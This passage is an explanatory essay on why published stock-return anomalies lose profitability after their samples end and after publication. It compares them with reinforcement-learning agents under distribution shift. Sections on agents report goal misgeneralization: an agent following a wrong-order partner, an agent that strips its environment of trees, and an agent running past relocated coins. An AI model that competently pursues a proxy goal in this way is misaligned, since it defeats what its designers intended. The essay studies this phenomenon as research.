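# Why Learned Strategies Fail in New Regimes: Evidence from the Decay of Published Market Anomalies

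## Anomalies, agents and the ways a learned strategy can fail

A learned strategy is a rule for acting that a person or an algorithm settled on because it worked in past data. It may go on working, or it may stop once conditions differ from those in the data. The stock market holds an unusually long record of which happens. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, count more than 200 characteristics of companies that top finance journals reported as predictors of stock returns between 1973 and 2016. Each of these findings comes with a sample period and a publication date, and anyone with the data can go on computing its return month after month. On average they earned much less afterwards: 58% less after publication, across the 97 predictors that McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*

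Computer scientists study the same problem by experiment. They train an agent, a program that learns to act by trial and error, then change its surroundings and watch what it does. They can control conditions in a way that nobody can in a stock market, though mostly in small artificial worlds such as mazes and video games. The comparison with anomalies is limited because an anomaly is a fixed rule, while an agent may act as if it has a goal and so can fail in a way that no anomaly can.

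### Building an anomaly

An anomaly is a published rule that sorts stocks by some characteristic and has earned returns that standard risk models do not explain. The characteristic might be a company's profitability, its size or recent changes in its share price. A simple example is momentum, in which stocks that have recently risen tend to keep outperforming stocks that have recently fallen.

To turn momentum into a strategy, an investor ranks all stocks at the start of a month by their return over, say, the previous six months. The investor buys equal amounts of the stocks in the top fifth and sells short those in the bottom fifth, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. The month's long-short return is the return on the top fifth minus the return on the bottom fifth. The investor repeats the process each month for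 as many years as the data allow. A general rise in the market helps the stocks bought and hurts the short positions, so most of the market's ups and downs cancel.

Researchers simulate these trades on past data, and each simulated trade should use only information that was available on its date. Using later information is called look-ahead, and it can make a worthless trading rule look excellent. An example would be ranking stocks in March by profits that companies first reported in May.

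Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, ran the momentum strategy on American stocks from 1965 to 1989. They compared the top and bottom tenths rather than fifths and held each position for six months, but the logic is the same. These are their results, with returns and alphas per month:

| | Past winners | Past losers | Winners minus losers |
|---|---|---|---|
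| Average return | 1.74% | 0.79% | 0.95% |
| Slope on the market | 1.28 | 1.36 | −0.08 |
| Alpha | 0.70% | −0.30% | 1.00% |

The long-short return here is 95 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month, which is large for an anomaly. The median in Chen and Welch's collection was 48, in data through 2005.

The t-statistic helps judge whether the 95 basis points could be chance. It divides an estimate by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that random variation puts into the estimate. A t-statistic far from zero is hard to explain by chance, and researchers commonly ask for about 2. Jegadeesh and Titman's is 3.07, which implies a standard error of 31 basis points. Over 300 months, that corresponds to a return that typically swings by more than 5% from one month to the next. If someone ran the same strategy for only five years, with the same average and the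 same swings, the expected t-statistic would drop to about 1.4. A genuine anomaly can therefore look like noise for years after its publication, and one that has disappeared can still appear to work.

The other two rows of the table address a different concern, that the strategy merely holds riskier stocks. Exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common style, such as small companies, and alpha is the rest. The slope measures how strongly a group of stocks moves with the market. The winners tended to gain 1.28% when the market gained 1%. The losers moved even more, so subtracting their slope from the winners' leaves −0.08, which is almost no market exposure. If the market beats Treasury bills by 0.5% in a month, exposure contributes −0.08 × 0.5%, or −0.04%, which makes alpha slightly higher than the raw return. Jegadeesh and Titman found a slightly higher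 alpha, so holding the market explains none of momentum's profit in their sample. But alpha depends on the model, and if an analyst adds another style, some of the alpha may be counted as exposure instead.

The momentum strategy also has many versions. Jegadeesh and Titman tried 32, with average returns between 0.32% and 1.49% a month. Dartmouth's *Detail for Monthly Momentum Factor (Mom)* describes a version that many researchers download. This version ranks stocks by their return over the past year, skipping the latest month. It subtracts the return of the bottom 30% from that of the top 30%, separately for small and large companies, and averages the two differences. Each of these minor decisions gives researchers a chance to pick whatever happened to work.

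An anomaly's history can be divided into three periods. The in-sample months are those the original study used, the post-sample months fall between the end of that sample and publication, and the post-publication months run from publication on. For the predictors McLean and Pontiff studied, these periods averaged 323, 56 and 156 months.

### A trained agent in the same terms

An agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy over many rounds to raise the total reward. An environment can be a game level, a country's market or a period of time. In a typical experiment, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gave agents pictures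 of small mazes. Reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, earned +1, and every other step earned −0.1. After three million training steps, agents rewarded for reaching red crosses had a policy for finding them.

The policy corresponds to the sorting rule, reward to return, and the training environments to the in-sample months. Deployment, when people use the finished agent, corresponds to the months that follow. The analogy is inexact. A momentum rule has a few settings that its inventors can state in a sentence, while a policy is usually stored in a neural network whose numbers nobody can read as a rule. A paper portfolio also doesn't affect prices, whereas each action an agent takes helps determine what it encounters next.

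*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the starting situation, in what the agent observes, in how its choices turn into actual actions, in how the environment responds, and in the reward. Across published benchmarks and the paper's own small experiments, no learning method did best under every kind of change. Calling a strategy "robust" is therefore incomplete without naming the changes it is robust to. An out-of-distribution test checks this by running the strategy in environments that differ systematically from those used to train or select it.

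The environment can also change while a strategy is running, in which case it is called nonstationary. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models such an environment as a sequence of periods, each with its own fixed rules for responses and rewards. Each period is a regime, meaning that the relations between features and outcomes stay roughly the same throughout it. A feature is any property the strategy can use, such as a stock's past return or the colour of an object in a maze.

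The formula uses exact dates, but market regimes have no exact boundaries, so researchers have to choose where to divide their data. Chen and Welch split theirs at the end of 2005 to capture the spread of information technology and fast computerised trading. They think the exact date matters little as long as it falls after 2001, when American exchanges began quoting prices in decimals instead of fractions.

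### Three causes of decay

When a strategy earns less than it did in the data it was learned from, the original pattern may have been luck, the environment may have changed, or others may have reacted to the strategy. Several of these can be true at once.

A long search can turn up a strategy that worked only by luck. Jegadeesh and Titman recount that Levy, after examining 68 trading rules, reported in 1967 that buying stocks priced well above their average of the past 27 weeks brought large profits. Jensen and Bennington later tested that rule over mostly different years, and it did no better than buying stocks and holding them. Levy's rule is closely related to momentum, though, which did well in Jegadeesh and Titman's later sample, so the failure of a rule does not always discredit the idea behind it. The nearest equivalent in agents is a memorised route. Langosco, Koch and colleagues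 (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when training levels are not diverse enough, agents tend to memorise simple sequences of actions that work in those levels and fail elsewhere.

A pattern can also be real but depend on conditions that end. Decimal prices and electronic trading made it cheaper to buy and sell, so pricing errors too small to be worth correcting in 1985 were worth correcting in 2010. A robot that learned to walk on dry floors has the same kind of problem on a wet one.

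A reaction is a change in the environment caused by the strategy being known or used. When enough investors buy the stocks that a published anomaly favours, the prices of those stocks rise straight away, leaving less of a gain for later buyers. The reverse happens when investors short the stocks it disfavours. This assumes that the anomaly reflected mispricing. McLean and Pontiff contrast it with the economist John Cochrane's argument that if the extra return compensates investors for bearing risk, publicity gives them no reason to change their portfolios, and the return should persist.

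This worry predates the anomalies. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it brings about, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The machine-learning survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once somebody deploys that model. The settings that were best for the old data are usually no longer best for D(θ). For example, borrowers change their payment habits to suit a bank's credit model. The data can also change without anyone trying to game the model. When a navigation app recommends the fastest way home from a concert, the crowd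 that takes the advice causes a traffic jam on that road.

An agent can cause such a change by itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it stripped most of its environments bare, and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less.

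Changes and reactions are hard to separate because one can enable the other. Cheap electronic trading altered the market for everyone and also lowered the cost of acting on published anomalies. Chen and Welch's comparison of the years before and after 2005 measures both effects together.

### Two forms of failure

The causes above explain why a strategy stops being profitable. For an agent, what it does instead also matters. An agent in a new environment may no longer act competently towards any goal, which is a capability failure. Or it may act competently towards a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. This is called goal misgeneralization, and the correct reward distinguishes it from the more familiar case in which designers reward the wrong thing by mistake.

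Shah and colleagues show both forms of failure in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that did so. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they left the view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new bot around the obstacles and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by standing still.

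In training, "follow your partner" had earned the same reward as the intended goal, "visit the spheres in order". "Follow your partner" is a proxy goal, meaning that it earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that when the training environments are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new environments. A correct reward does not rule this out, because both goals satisfy it in training.

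The two forms need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of how its world works. Improving that model should reduce capability failures. But if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, the same improvement can make matters worse, because it helps the agent reach that goal more efficiently.

A spurious feature often connects a changed environment to one of these forms. Such a feature predicts the outcome in training only because of conditions that may not hold elsewhere. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple demonstration with artificial data, in which a common cause links a feature to the outcome and the direction of the relationship reverses in a second environment. A predictor that relied on the feature made errors about 18 times as large in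 the second environment as in training, and more training data did not help. The errors of a predictor that took the common cause into account were only 1.06 times as large.

For an agent, the result depends on how it used the feature. If it used the feature to navigate, it loses the skill. If it used the feature to identify its goal, it keeps the skill but heads for the wrong place. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a game-playing agent that had always found its coin at the right-hand end of a level ran past coins placed anywhere else.

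An anomaly fails in neither of these ways. In a market where momentum has stopped paying, the rule still ranks, buys and shorts as it did before. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour, that it is optimising some reward or that it is a mere "device" carrying out a fixed procedure. The term applies only when reward is low and the first explanation fits better. An anomaly is a device by construction, so the market record can inform a judgement about luck, change and reaction, but not about which goal an agent will pursue.

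Saying that an agent has a goal need not imply that it wants anything. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs well at the corresponding task, whatever happens inside the agent. There is some evidence that the description is more than a figure of speech. Brown and Young had 108 maze agents choose between pairs of objects, most of which the agents had not trained on, and nothing in the training dictated a choice. Each agent's choices still fitted a simple ranking, in which one score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. These were toy mazes, and the agents had one or two stages of training, whereas today's frontier AI systems go through several. In the mazes, preferences from the first stage outlasted the second.

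## Comparing returns before, during and after the original sample

Luck, investors' reaction and a changed environment should affect returns differently around the end of the original sample and the date of publication, so these two dates help distinguish the causes of decay. If an anomaly's return was due only to luck, it should vanish as soon as the sample ends, because the luck was specific to those months. Investors can't react to an anomaly until they hear about it, which most do through publication. The environment can change at any time, but because anomalies are published on different dates, a single change will affect some before publication and others after it.

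McLean and Pontiff built their study on this idea. They took 97 anomalies from 80 studies in finance, accounting and economics journals. All were statistically significant in the original papers, and they could rebuild each one, at least roughly, from public data. For each anomaly, they calculated monthly long-short returns until 2013, using the top and bottom fifths of stocks.

### One regression, two coefficients

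They then fitted a single equation to all the monthly returns:

R_it = a_i + b₁ × PostSample_it + b₂ × PostPublication_it + e_it

R_it is the long-short return of anomaly i in month t. PostSample equals 1 in post-sample months and 0 otherwise, and PostPublication equals 1 in post-publication months and 0 otherwise. The fixed effect a_i is a constant for each anomaly that represents its in-sample level of return, so the equation compares each anomaly with its own earlier returns. The term e_it is the month's noise. The coefficient b₁ is the average change in return from in-sample to post-sample months, and b₂ is the average change from in-sample to post-publication months.

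The average in-sample return was 58.2 basis points a month. If only one explanation were at work, the coefficients would take these values, in basis points:

| | b₁ (post-sample) | b₂ (post-publication) |
|---|---|---|
| Luck only | −58.2 | −58.2 |
| Mispricing that investors remove on publication | 0 | −58.2 |
| Reward for bearing risk | 0 | 0 |
| McLean and Pontiff's estimate | −15.0 | −33.7 |

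The estimates match none of the pure cases. Dividing them by 58.2 gives a decline of 26% after the sample and 58% after publication. McLean and Pontiff rejected the hypotheses that returns stay the same after publication and that they disappear. They also rejected the hypothesis that the two coefficients are equal (p = 0.024), as luck alone would make them. Twelve of the anomalies had t-statistics below 1.5 even in their original sample periods, which suggests that the rebuilt versions were poor copies. Without those twelve, the declines are 28% and 59%.

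The simple averages give slightly different percentages from the regression. The average anomaly earned 58.2 basis points in-sample, 40.2 post-sample and 26.4 post-publication, which implies declines of 31% and 55%. The simple averages count every anomaly equally, whereas the regression pools the monthly returns, so anomalies with longer records count for more. If one anomaly's average return is 10 basis points lower across 100 post-sample months and another's is 40 lower across 20 months, the simple average of the two drops is 25, but weighting by months gives 15. The regression's actual weights also depend on the number of in-sample months.

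### Why 26% is an upper bound on luck

Anything that lowers returns between the end of the sample and publication goes into b₁. That includes both the disappearance of luck, which McLean and Pontiff call statistical bias, and early trading. On average the studies appeared on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, about a year before journal publication, and some investors read working papers. If their trades reduced returns before publication, luck accounts for less than the full 26%.

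Any luck in the original returns should be gone once the sample ends, so it should explain no more of the decline after publication than before. Subtracting the 26% decline before publication from the 58% decline after it leaves 32 percentage points for something that began with publication. If part of the 26% was early trading, the full effect of investors learning about the anomalies is larger than 32 points, which is why McLean and Pontiff call 32 a lower bound. For example, if luck accounted for 15 of the 26 points and early trading for 11, learning would account for 32 + 11 = 43 points in all.

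The post-sample months may not be a fair test of luck. Publication takes years, and a study whose anomaly collapsed in the meantime may never have come out. The anomalies that were published would then have unusually high post-sample returns, and b₁ would understate luck. Average returns in the first 12 months after the sample were virtually the same as in-sample, and only afterwards did they drop by more than 20 basis points. A drop due to luck should have begun as soon as the sample ended, so the delay is consistent with this kind of selection. McLean and Pontiff draw a more favourable conclusion, that researchers did not pick end dates to flatter their results, since returns would then have dropped at once. A single year of returns is also noisy enough that the delay may mean little.

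The bounds also hold only if nothing else changed between the two periods. Trading became cheaper over these decades, and each anomaly's post-publication months come last, so a general decline in all anomalies could be mistaken for an effect of publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore added a fixed effect for each calendar month, which in effect compares published and not-yet-published anomalies in the same month. The post-publication decline was still 31.0 basis points, or 53%. The fixed effects remove any change that affected all anomalies alike, but not one that hurt the published anomalies more.

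The 26% estimate is also imprecise. The standard error of b₁ is 7.7 basis points, so a conventional 95% interval for the post-sample decline runs from about zero to 30 basis points, the upper end being roughly half of the original return. The logic may make 26% an upper bound on luck's share on average, but the data are also compatible with a considerably larger share.

### Which anomalies lost most, and who was trading

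The anomalies with the highest in-sample returns lost the most after publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that the decline was close to 55% of the in-sample return, so an anomaly that had earned 100 basis points a month lost about 55, and one that had earned 30 lost about 17. Luck could produce this pattern, because unusually high returns are more likely to be partly due to luck. Investors' reaction to publication could also produce it, because they have the most to gain from trading on the most profitable anomalies.

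The decline was less clearly related to the type of anomaly. Anomalies that use only price and trading data, such as momentum, had the highest returns before publication and the largest decline afterwards, though the difference from the rest was not statistically significant. Returns declined least for anomalies based on ratios of accounting figures to share price.

Comparing anomalies by trading cost should distinguish the explanations better. If investors remove mispricing, they should leave more of it where trading is expensive or risky, as in small companies or in stocks whose prices move largely independently of the market. Anomalies concentrated in such stocks did earn more after publication, but they had also earned more before it. For most measures of cost, McLean and Pontiff found no significant difference in how much returns declined. The results therefore fit mispricing that is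 expensive or risky to exploit, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of publication.

Trading data provide more direct evidence. After publication, the number of shares traded in the stocks that an anomaly selects was 18.7% higher than in-sample, after adjusting for the general growth in trading. Short selling also shifted, as expected, towards the stocks an anomaly disfavours. In-sample, the percentage of shares sold short was 0.14 points higher for these stocks than for the stocks the anomaly favours. Compared with in-sample, this gap was 0.17 points wider in the post-sample months and 0.32 points wider after publication, when it reached about three times its original size. McLean and Pontiff did not adjust for the growth of short selling over time, so some of the widening may have nothing to do with the papers. Still, both measures increased before publication, which supports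 their view that early trading caused part of the 26% decline.

The decline was also gradual. Returns stayed at roughly their post-sample level for the first two years after publication, then fell to more than 40 basis points below the in-sample level in the third and fourth years. The shortfall narrowed in the fifth year and was about 34 basis points in the long run. This pattern is consistent with knowledge spreading slowly among investors, though the yearly figures are imprecise.

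### Running the test backwards

Someone who suspects that a maze agent has memorised its levels can generate a thousand new ones before anybody has reacted to the agent. Market researchers get only one month of new data each month, and most of it comes after publication. They can also look for older data that the original study did not use, from the pre-sample months when nobody could have read the study.

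*The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (Linnainmaa and Roberts, 2017) reports such a test. Most studies of accounting anomalies use data starting around 1963, because Compustat, the standard database of company accounts, has good coverage only from about then. Linnainmaa and Roberts used Moody's manuals, which are printed volumes of company accounts, to extend the data for 36 accounting anomalies back to 1926. This added 37 years for most of them.

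The three explanations predict different returns in those years. If an anomaly was luck, it should be weak before the sample as well as after. If it was mispricing, it should if anything be stronger before, because trading costs in the 1920s were almost twice those of the 1960s and information was harder to get. If it was a reward for risk, the period should not matter unless the risks investors care about changed.

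The average anomaly earned 8 basis points a month before its original sample, 29 during it and 9 afterwards. Of the 36, 28 had significantly positive returns in-sample and eight in the pre-sample months. Only one of the 34 with enough later data had them post-sample, a period that here includes the months after publication. But the average conceals several patterns, as a few of the anomalies show (in basis points a month):

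| | Pre-sample | In-sample | After the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market | 44 | 46 | 31 |
| Asset growth | 6 | 40 | 5 |
| Change in asset turnover | 7 | 49 | −5 |
| Change in net working capital | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Gross profitability | 0 | 26 | 23 |

Book-to-market, which favours companies whose accounting value is high relative to their share price, held up before, during and after its original sample. Two other strategies worked only in their original samples, a pattern luck would produce: asset growth, which favours companies that expand slowly, and the change in asset turnover (sales per dollar of assets). The change in net working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) was as strong before its sample as during it and then vanished, so luck is a poor explanation and a reaction or a new regime is a better one. Each of these figures is noisy on its own, especially the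 later ones.

After allowing for exposure to the market, company size and value, gross profitability has a pre-sample alpha of 35 basis points, not far below the in-sample 43. Without that adjustment, it seems to have started working only in 1963, because profitable companies tend to be expensive, and a strategy that buys them is partly betting against value stocks, which did well in the early decades. *The profitability and investment premium* (Wahal, 2019), which uses hand-collected data for 1940 to 1963, also finds that profitability predicted returns once value was taken into account, but that investment did not.

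The same adjustment reduces the pre-sample shortfall in Linnainmaa and Roberts's overall result from more than 70% to 36%. With the adjustment, the average alpha was 17 basis points before the sample, 27 during it and 12 after.

### Luck or an older regime

Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute most of the weakness to data snooping, which means searching the same data until something looks significant. Arbitrage, the trading that removes mispricing, is not a plausible explanation for the early years, because no investor in 1935 could have traded on a paper from 2008, and exploiting a pattern found independently would have cost more than it did later. The different regime could also explain the weakness in those years. The economy of the 1930s differed from that of the 1980s, so a characteristic that was informative about a company in one period may not have been in the other.

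To test this, Linnainmaa and Roberts used the fact that the original samples start in different years. If some event in the 1960s had created the anomalies, they should all have become profitable at about the same time, regardless of when their samples start. So for each anomaly whose sample began after 1963, they looked at the months between 1963 and that start date. Average returns in those months were 15 basis points lower than the in-sample average of 30 basis points. When they repeated the test from 1973, returns were 24 basis points lower than the in-sample average of 31. A regime explanation would therefore need many separate breaks, each affecting a different anomaly at about the time its sample happened to begin.

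This is a good argument against a single break, but the evidence is weaker in the versions that start between 1965 and 1969. There the gap in average returns is only 7 to 13 basis points and not statistically significant, although the gaps in alpha are steadier. Linnainmaa and Roberts also checked why the original researchers had left out the earlier years. The main reason was that they wanted to use the same period throughout a study, and some other data source started later. Even without cheating, if many researchers test many ideas on whatever period is convenient and journals publish the ones that worked, the published ones will tend to look best in those periods.

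Some anomalies do seem to depend on the period. Those based on physical investment and share issuance were significant in the pre-sample period but not after the sample. Those based on sales, earnings and total outside financing showed the opposite pattern. Over the same century, American companies shifted from factories and inventories towards research and other intangible assets, much of which accountants record as expenses in the income statement, and came to rely more on debt. Linnainmaa and Roberts suggest that these shifts changed which parts of a company's accounts are informative.

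*Another Look at Market Responses to Tangible and Intangible Information*, a follow-up to a 2006 paper, provides a more specific case. A company's book value can grow because it retains profits or because it sells new shares. In later data, growth in book value had no reliable relation to future returns after allowing for share issuance. Before 1963, companies issued and bought back far fewer shares, and growth in book value did not predict returns at all. That is a real failure of the anomaly in a backward test, but it may have occurred because share issuance, the component that mattered, was scarce in the older market.

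The backward test also weakens one of McLean and Pontiff's arguments about how investors react. They found that before publication, an anomaly's returns moved with those of other unpublished anomalies (a slope of 0.75) and hardly at all with those of published ones. After publication, the first slope fell to 0.07 and the second rose to 0.64. They attributed this change to investors who trade many published anomalies together, so that the anomalies' returns rise and fall as those investors add or withdraw money.

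Linnainmaa and Roberts reproduced the change around the end of the sample, then looked for it around the beginning. Before its sample began, an anomaly had a slope of 0.05 on in-sample anomalies and 0.55 on other pre-sample ones. Once it was in-sample, the slopes were 0.74 and 0.07. This change is as sharp as the one at the end of the sample, and investors reading the research can't have caused it. They propose a statistical reason. In 2004, for instance, 29 of their anomalies were past the end of their samples and only seven were still in-sample. An average of 29 anomalies tracks their common movements better than an average of seven, and any given anomaly is more likely to belong to the larger group. So anomalies will seem to move with their own group even if nobody trades them as one. This undermines the evidence from correlations, but doesn't affect the evidence from trading volume and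 short selling.

### The market before 1926

A second test on data from before the original sample points the other way. The standard database of American share prices, from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), starts in 1926. Baltussen, Van Vliet and Van Vliet (2021), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns before 1926 (and beyond)*, assembled prices, dividends and market values for 1,488 major stocks from 1866 to 1926. They tested momentum, value, company size, short-term reversal (buying last month's losers) and a low-risk strategy (buying stocks that move little with the market), using portfolios much like the small-and-large momentum version described earlier.

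The long-short returns averaged 4.22% a year before 1927 and 5.07% from 1927 to 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the earlier period, momentum earned 6.13% a year, the low-risk strategy earned 6.63%, and the strategy based on company size earned nothing. Only short-term reversal had a significantly lower return in the earlier period. The correlations among the strategies did not change significantly overall.

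*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns Around the World* (Braggion, Driessen and Moore, 2025) provides further evidence for momentum, which appeared in almost all of the nine stock markets in its 1900–1925 data, before anyone had documented it.

### Why the results differ

The main reason is probably the choice of anomalies. Linnainmaa and Roberts took every accounting anomaly their data allowed, including many that few investors have heard of. Baltussen and colleagues took a handful of the best known, to avoid picking lucky results through a search of their own. But those anomalies are famous partly because they kept working when other researchers retested them, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a typical published rule.

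The studies mostly agree on the anomalies they both cover. Book-to-market was about as strong before its original sample as during it, and Davis (1994), in *The Cross-Section of Realized Stock Returns*, had already found that book-to-market and two similar measures predicted returns between 1940 and 1963. Linnainmaa and Roberts also count momentum among the anomalies that are likely to be real. The studies disagree about the less famous accounting anomalies, and the 1866 data cannot settle this because Baltussen and colleagues did not test any strategy that needs accounts. Even in 1926, only 55% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange reported their sales, so they had to measure value by dividends.

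The two studies also use different comparison periods. Linnainmaa and Roberts compare the pre-sample months with each anomaly's original sample. Baltussen and colleagues compare theirs with all of 1927 to 2019, which includes the original samples, decades before them and the years after publication. If returns fell after publication, the 1927 to 2019 average is lower than the in-sample average, so comparing the older data with the original samples alone would be a harder test.

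The results also depend on how the data are selected and measured. Baltussen and colleagues removed more than half of their monthly observations, mainly to exclude stocks that seldom traded, and weighted the rest by market value. With equal weights, the size strategy becomes significant, because small banks then count as much as large railroads. The result for the value strategy depends on adjusting for market exposure. Its raw return before 1927 was 2.76% a year, with a t-statistic of 1.40, but its alpha was 7.11%, because the stocks it shorted, which paid little or no dividend, moved much more with the market than the stocks it bought.

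Revisions to CRSP, the standard database, can change a study's findings. Two earlier studies had found no reliable evidence that companies issuing shares went on to earn low returns before 1963. Linnainmaa and Roberts did find such evidence, apparently because CRSP had since made more than 4,000 corrections to its historical share counts. Such cases seem to be exceptions. *Rewriting CRSP's History* (Schwarz, Walter and Weiss, 2026) examined a later revision that altered nearly a tenth of all monthly stock returns. The changes were concentrated partly in early periods, but average long-short returns and their statistical significance hardly changed.

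Baltussen has drawn a much broader conclusion than these results allow. In CFA Institute's *Factor Premiums* (2024), he described the returns to such strategies as "eternal" and said that they do not decay outside the original samples. But the same article shows that the returns to several of these strategies lost statistical significance in the later part of the record since 1926. All three researchers disclosed that they worked for an asset manager that sells products based on these strategies. Their current abstract, revised in May 2026 under the title *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns before CRSP*, is more careful, saying that returns do not materially decay "when unaffected by post-publication arbitrage".

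That qualification matters for anomalies such as momentum. If a strategy worked about as well before its original sample as during it, luck is unlikely to explain its success. If its return then falls after publication, the likely causes are that investors reacted to the publication or that the market changed. Dates alone are not enough to tell which.

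## Allowing for the number of strategies tried

Waiting for new data takes years, and McLean and Pontiff's upper bound on luck is an average across anomalies, so it gives little guidance on any single one. To judge a strategy sooner, an analyst can use the number of strategies tried to work out how good the best result would look if none of them had any value.

### The best of 200 worthless strategies

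Suppose 200 strategies all have a true average return of zero and their results are independent. Each t-statistic is then a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that one draw is below x is Φ(x), so the chance that all 200 are is Φ(x)²⁰⁰. Setting this to one half gives x = 2.70, the median of the highest t-statistic. Its mean is 2.75.

Jegadeesh and Titman's momentum strategy earned 95 basis points a month, with a standard error of 31. The best of 200 worthless strategies with the same standard error would appear to earn nearly as much, about 2.75 × 31 = 85 basis points a month.

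| Worthless strategies tried | Expected highest t-statistic | Chance that at least one exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | nearly 100% |

A researcher who can also reverse a losing strategy, shorting what it bought, has 400 chances of a lucky result instead of 200, and the expected best rises to about 3.0. Similarity between strategies reduces the number of separate chances. The 32 versions of momentum that Jegadeesh and Titman tried were closely related, so they provided far fewer than 32.

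### Raising the threshold

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, applied this reasoning to the whole field. They catalogued 316 factors, their term for the characteristics and sources of risk that researchers had proposed to explain differences in stock returns. They argued that after so much searching, a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0 instead of the usual 2.0.

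The simplest correction they used, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 316 tests below 5%, each test must be significant at 5%/316, or about 0.016%, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 3.78.

A field that publishes hundreds of findings can perhaps live with a few errors, so they also used a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. It ranks the p-values of all M tests from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k at which

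p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × α / (M × c(M)), where c(M) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M.

The researcher accepts the first k findings. α is the tolerated rate, and c(M) keeps the method valid however the tests depend on one another. The threshold is 3.39 at a tolerated rate of 1% and 2.78 at 5%. Momentum and book-to-market pass under every correction, but company size fails them all, which is consistent with its zero return before 1926.

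These figures count only the factors that appeared in papers. Harvey and colleagues estimate that 71% of all the factors researchers tried are missing from the record, and allowing for them raises the Bonferroni threshold to 4.01. But many of the 316 factors overlap. Counting only 113 of them lowers the threshold under Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, from 3.64 to 3.29, so even the lowest of these thresholds is above 2.0.

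They also concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. The thresholds alone don't establish that, because a strict threshold also rejects genuine patterns. In their hypothetical example, researchers test 700 factors and publish 100, half of which are false, while 100 of the 600 unpublished factors are genuine. A t-statistic of 2.5 may be too weak to rule out luck, but if strategies that work and strategies that don't were equally common to begin with, it is more likely to come from one that works.

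Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 452 anomalies. Only 35% reached a t-statistic of 1.96, and 18% reached 2.78. Some of the other 65% may have failed because Hou and colleagues changed how the portfolios were built, rather than because the original results were luck. They weighted companies by market value and limited the influence of the very smallest ones, so an anomaly that works only in tiny companies counts as a failure even if it is real. Chen and Welch also found much lower returns once they left such companies out. Jensen et al. (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, use a Bayesian analysis to dispute the pessimistic reading of these failures.

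### Estimating luck from the spread of results

A threshold gives a yes or a no, whereas an investor needs to know how much return to expect. Chen and Welch estimate this from how widely the t-statistics of all the anomalies are spread. They write each one as

t = θ + δ,

where θ is the value it would have without luck and δ is the luck, which has a variance of 1 by construction. They assume that θ is normally distributed around zero across anomalies and is independent of δ. The variances then add up, so Var(t) = Var(θ) + 1.

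The best estimate of θ for an anomaly with a given t is t multiplied by Cov(θ, t)/Var(t). Because luck is independent of θ, the covariance is just Var(θ), which equals Var(t) − 1. So the estimate is

[1 − 1/Var(t)] × t,

and multiplying by the standard error turns it into a return:

adjusted return = [1 − 1/Var(t)] × measured return.

The bracket is the share of the spread that luck doesn't explain. Three strategies with t-statistics of 0.5, 1.0 and 5.0 have a variance of about 6.1, so the share is 0.84 and an investor should believe most of what the data show. With t-statistics of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the variance is 0.25, which is less than luck alone would usually produce, so the formula sets the share to zero.

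Chen and Welch applied this to 170 anomalies among larger companies from 2006 onwards. The variance was 1.09, which makes the signal share 1 − 1/1.09, or about 0.08. The best survivor, a strategy that favours companies with high cash profits, had earned 66 basis points a month, which the adjustment reduces to about 6.

The result depends on the value the formula shrinks towards. The average anomaly in this group earned 8 basis points, and shrinking towards that instead of zero gives the best one 8 + 0.084 × (66 − 8), or about 13. Chen and Welch prefer zero because journals published these anomalies because they had worked, which automatically makes their average positive. But that selection can only inflate returns in the months the original studies used. Many of those samples ended before 2006, as momentum's did in 1989, so some of the 8 basis points may be real.

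The variance is also only an estimate. If the 170 results were independent, its standard error would be about 0.12, so the true variance could plausibly be 1.32. The signal share would then be 0.24, and the best survivor would keep 16 basis points. Because the formula applies the same discount to every anomaly, it would badly undervalue a single excellent strategy among 169 worthless ones.

### Mining 29,315 accounting ratios

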